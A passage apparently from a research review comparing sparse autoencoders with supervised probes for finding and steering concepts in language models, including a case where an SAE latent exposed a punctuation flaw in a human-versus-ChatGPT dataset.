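Nearly every comparison so far starts with a concept that someone has already named, which is where supervised methods are strongest. They can't fit a direction for an unnamed concept because it has no labels. This suggests using SAEs to discover unknown concepts and supervised methods to detect or steer known ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for the related point that a reusable set of latents can support exploration beyond a predefined prediction task.

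Kantamneni and colleagues found, for example, a latent that distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They had not been looking for punctuation, but the latent led them to discover that the dataset was flawed, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

They then showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed the same flaw. When they ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. But the probe needed the labelled dataset and gave only one direction to interpret. An SAE is more convenient because it can separate several reasons why two sets of texts differ, and public databases already describe many of its latents.

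Splitting a concept across latents matters less for discovery than for detection. A researcher who finds latents for disappointment, criticism of performances and negative views of film characters learns that the model represents how writers feel about films, even if no single latent covers every case. She could then collect labels and fit a direction. But the latents may not be a complete list of the model's concepts, because absorption and reconstruction error can both cause the search to miss one.

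Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar advice in their survey. For a known target, they recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe, and for control over the output, trying directions in the activations before turning to a dictionary. They see a stronger case for an SAE when the same latents can serve many questions, help with discovery, or offer a demonstrated gain in precision or efficiency. They also argue that existing studies can't show how much of any difference comes from the dictionary, because the studies vary the latent selection method and the steering method at the same time. They propose testing several dictionaries with the same selection rules and steering methods, and giving the supervised baselines the same labels and tuning effort.
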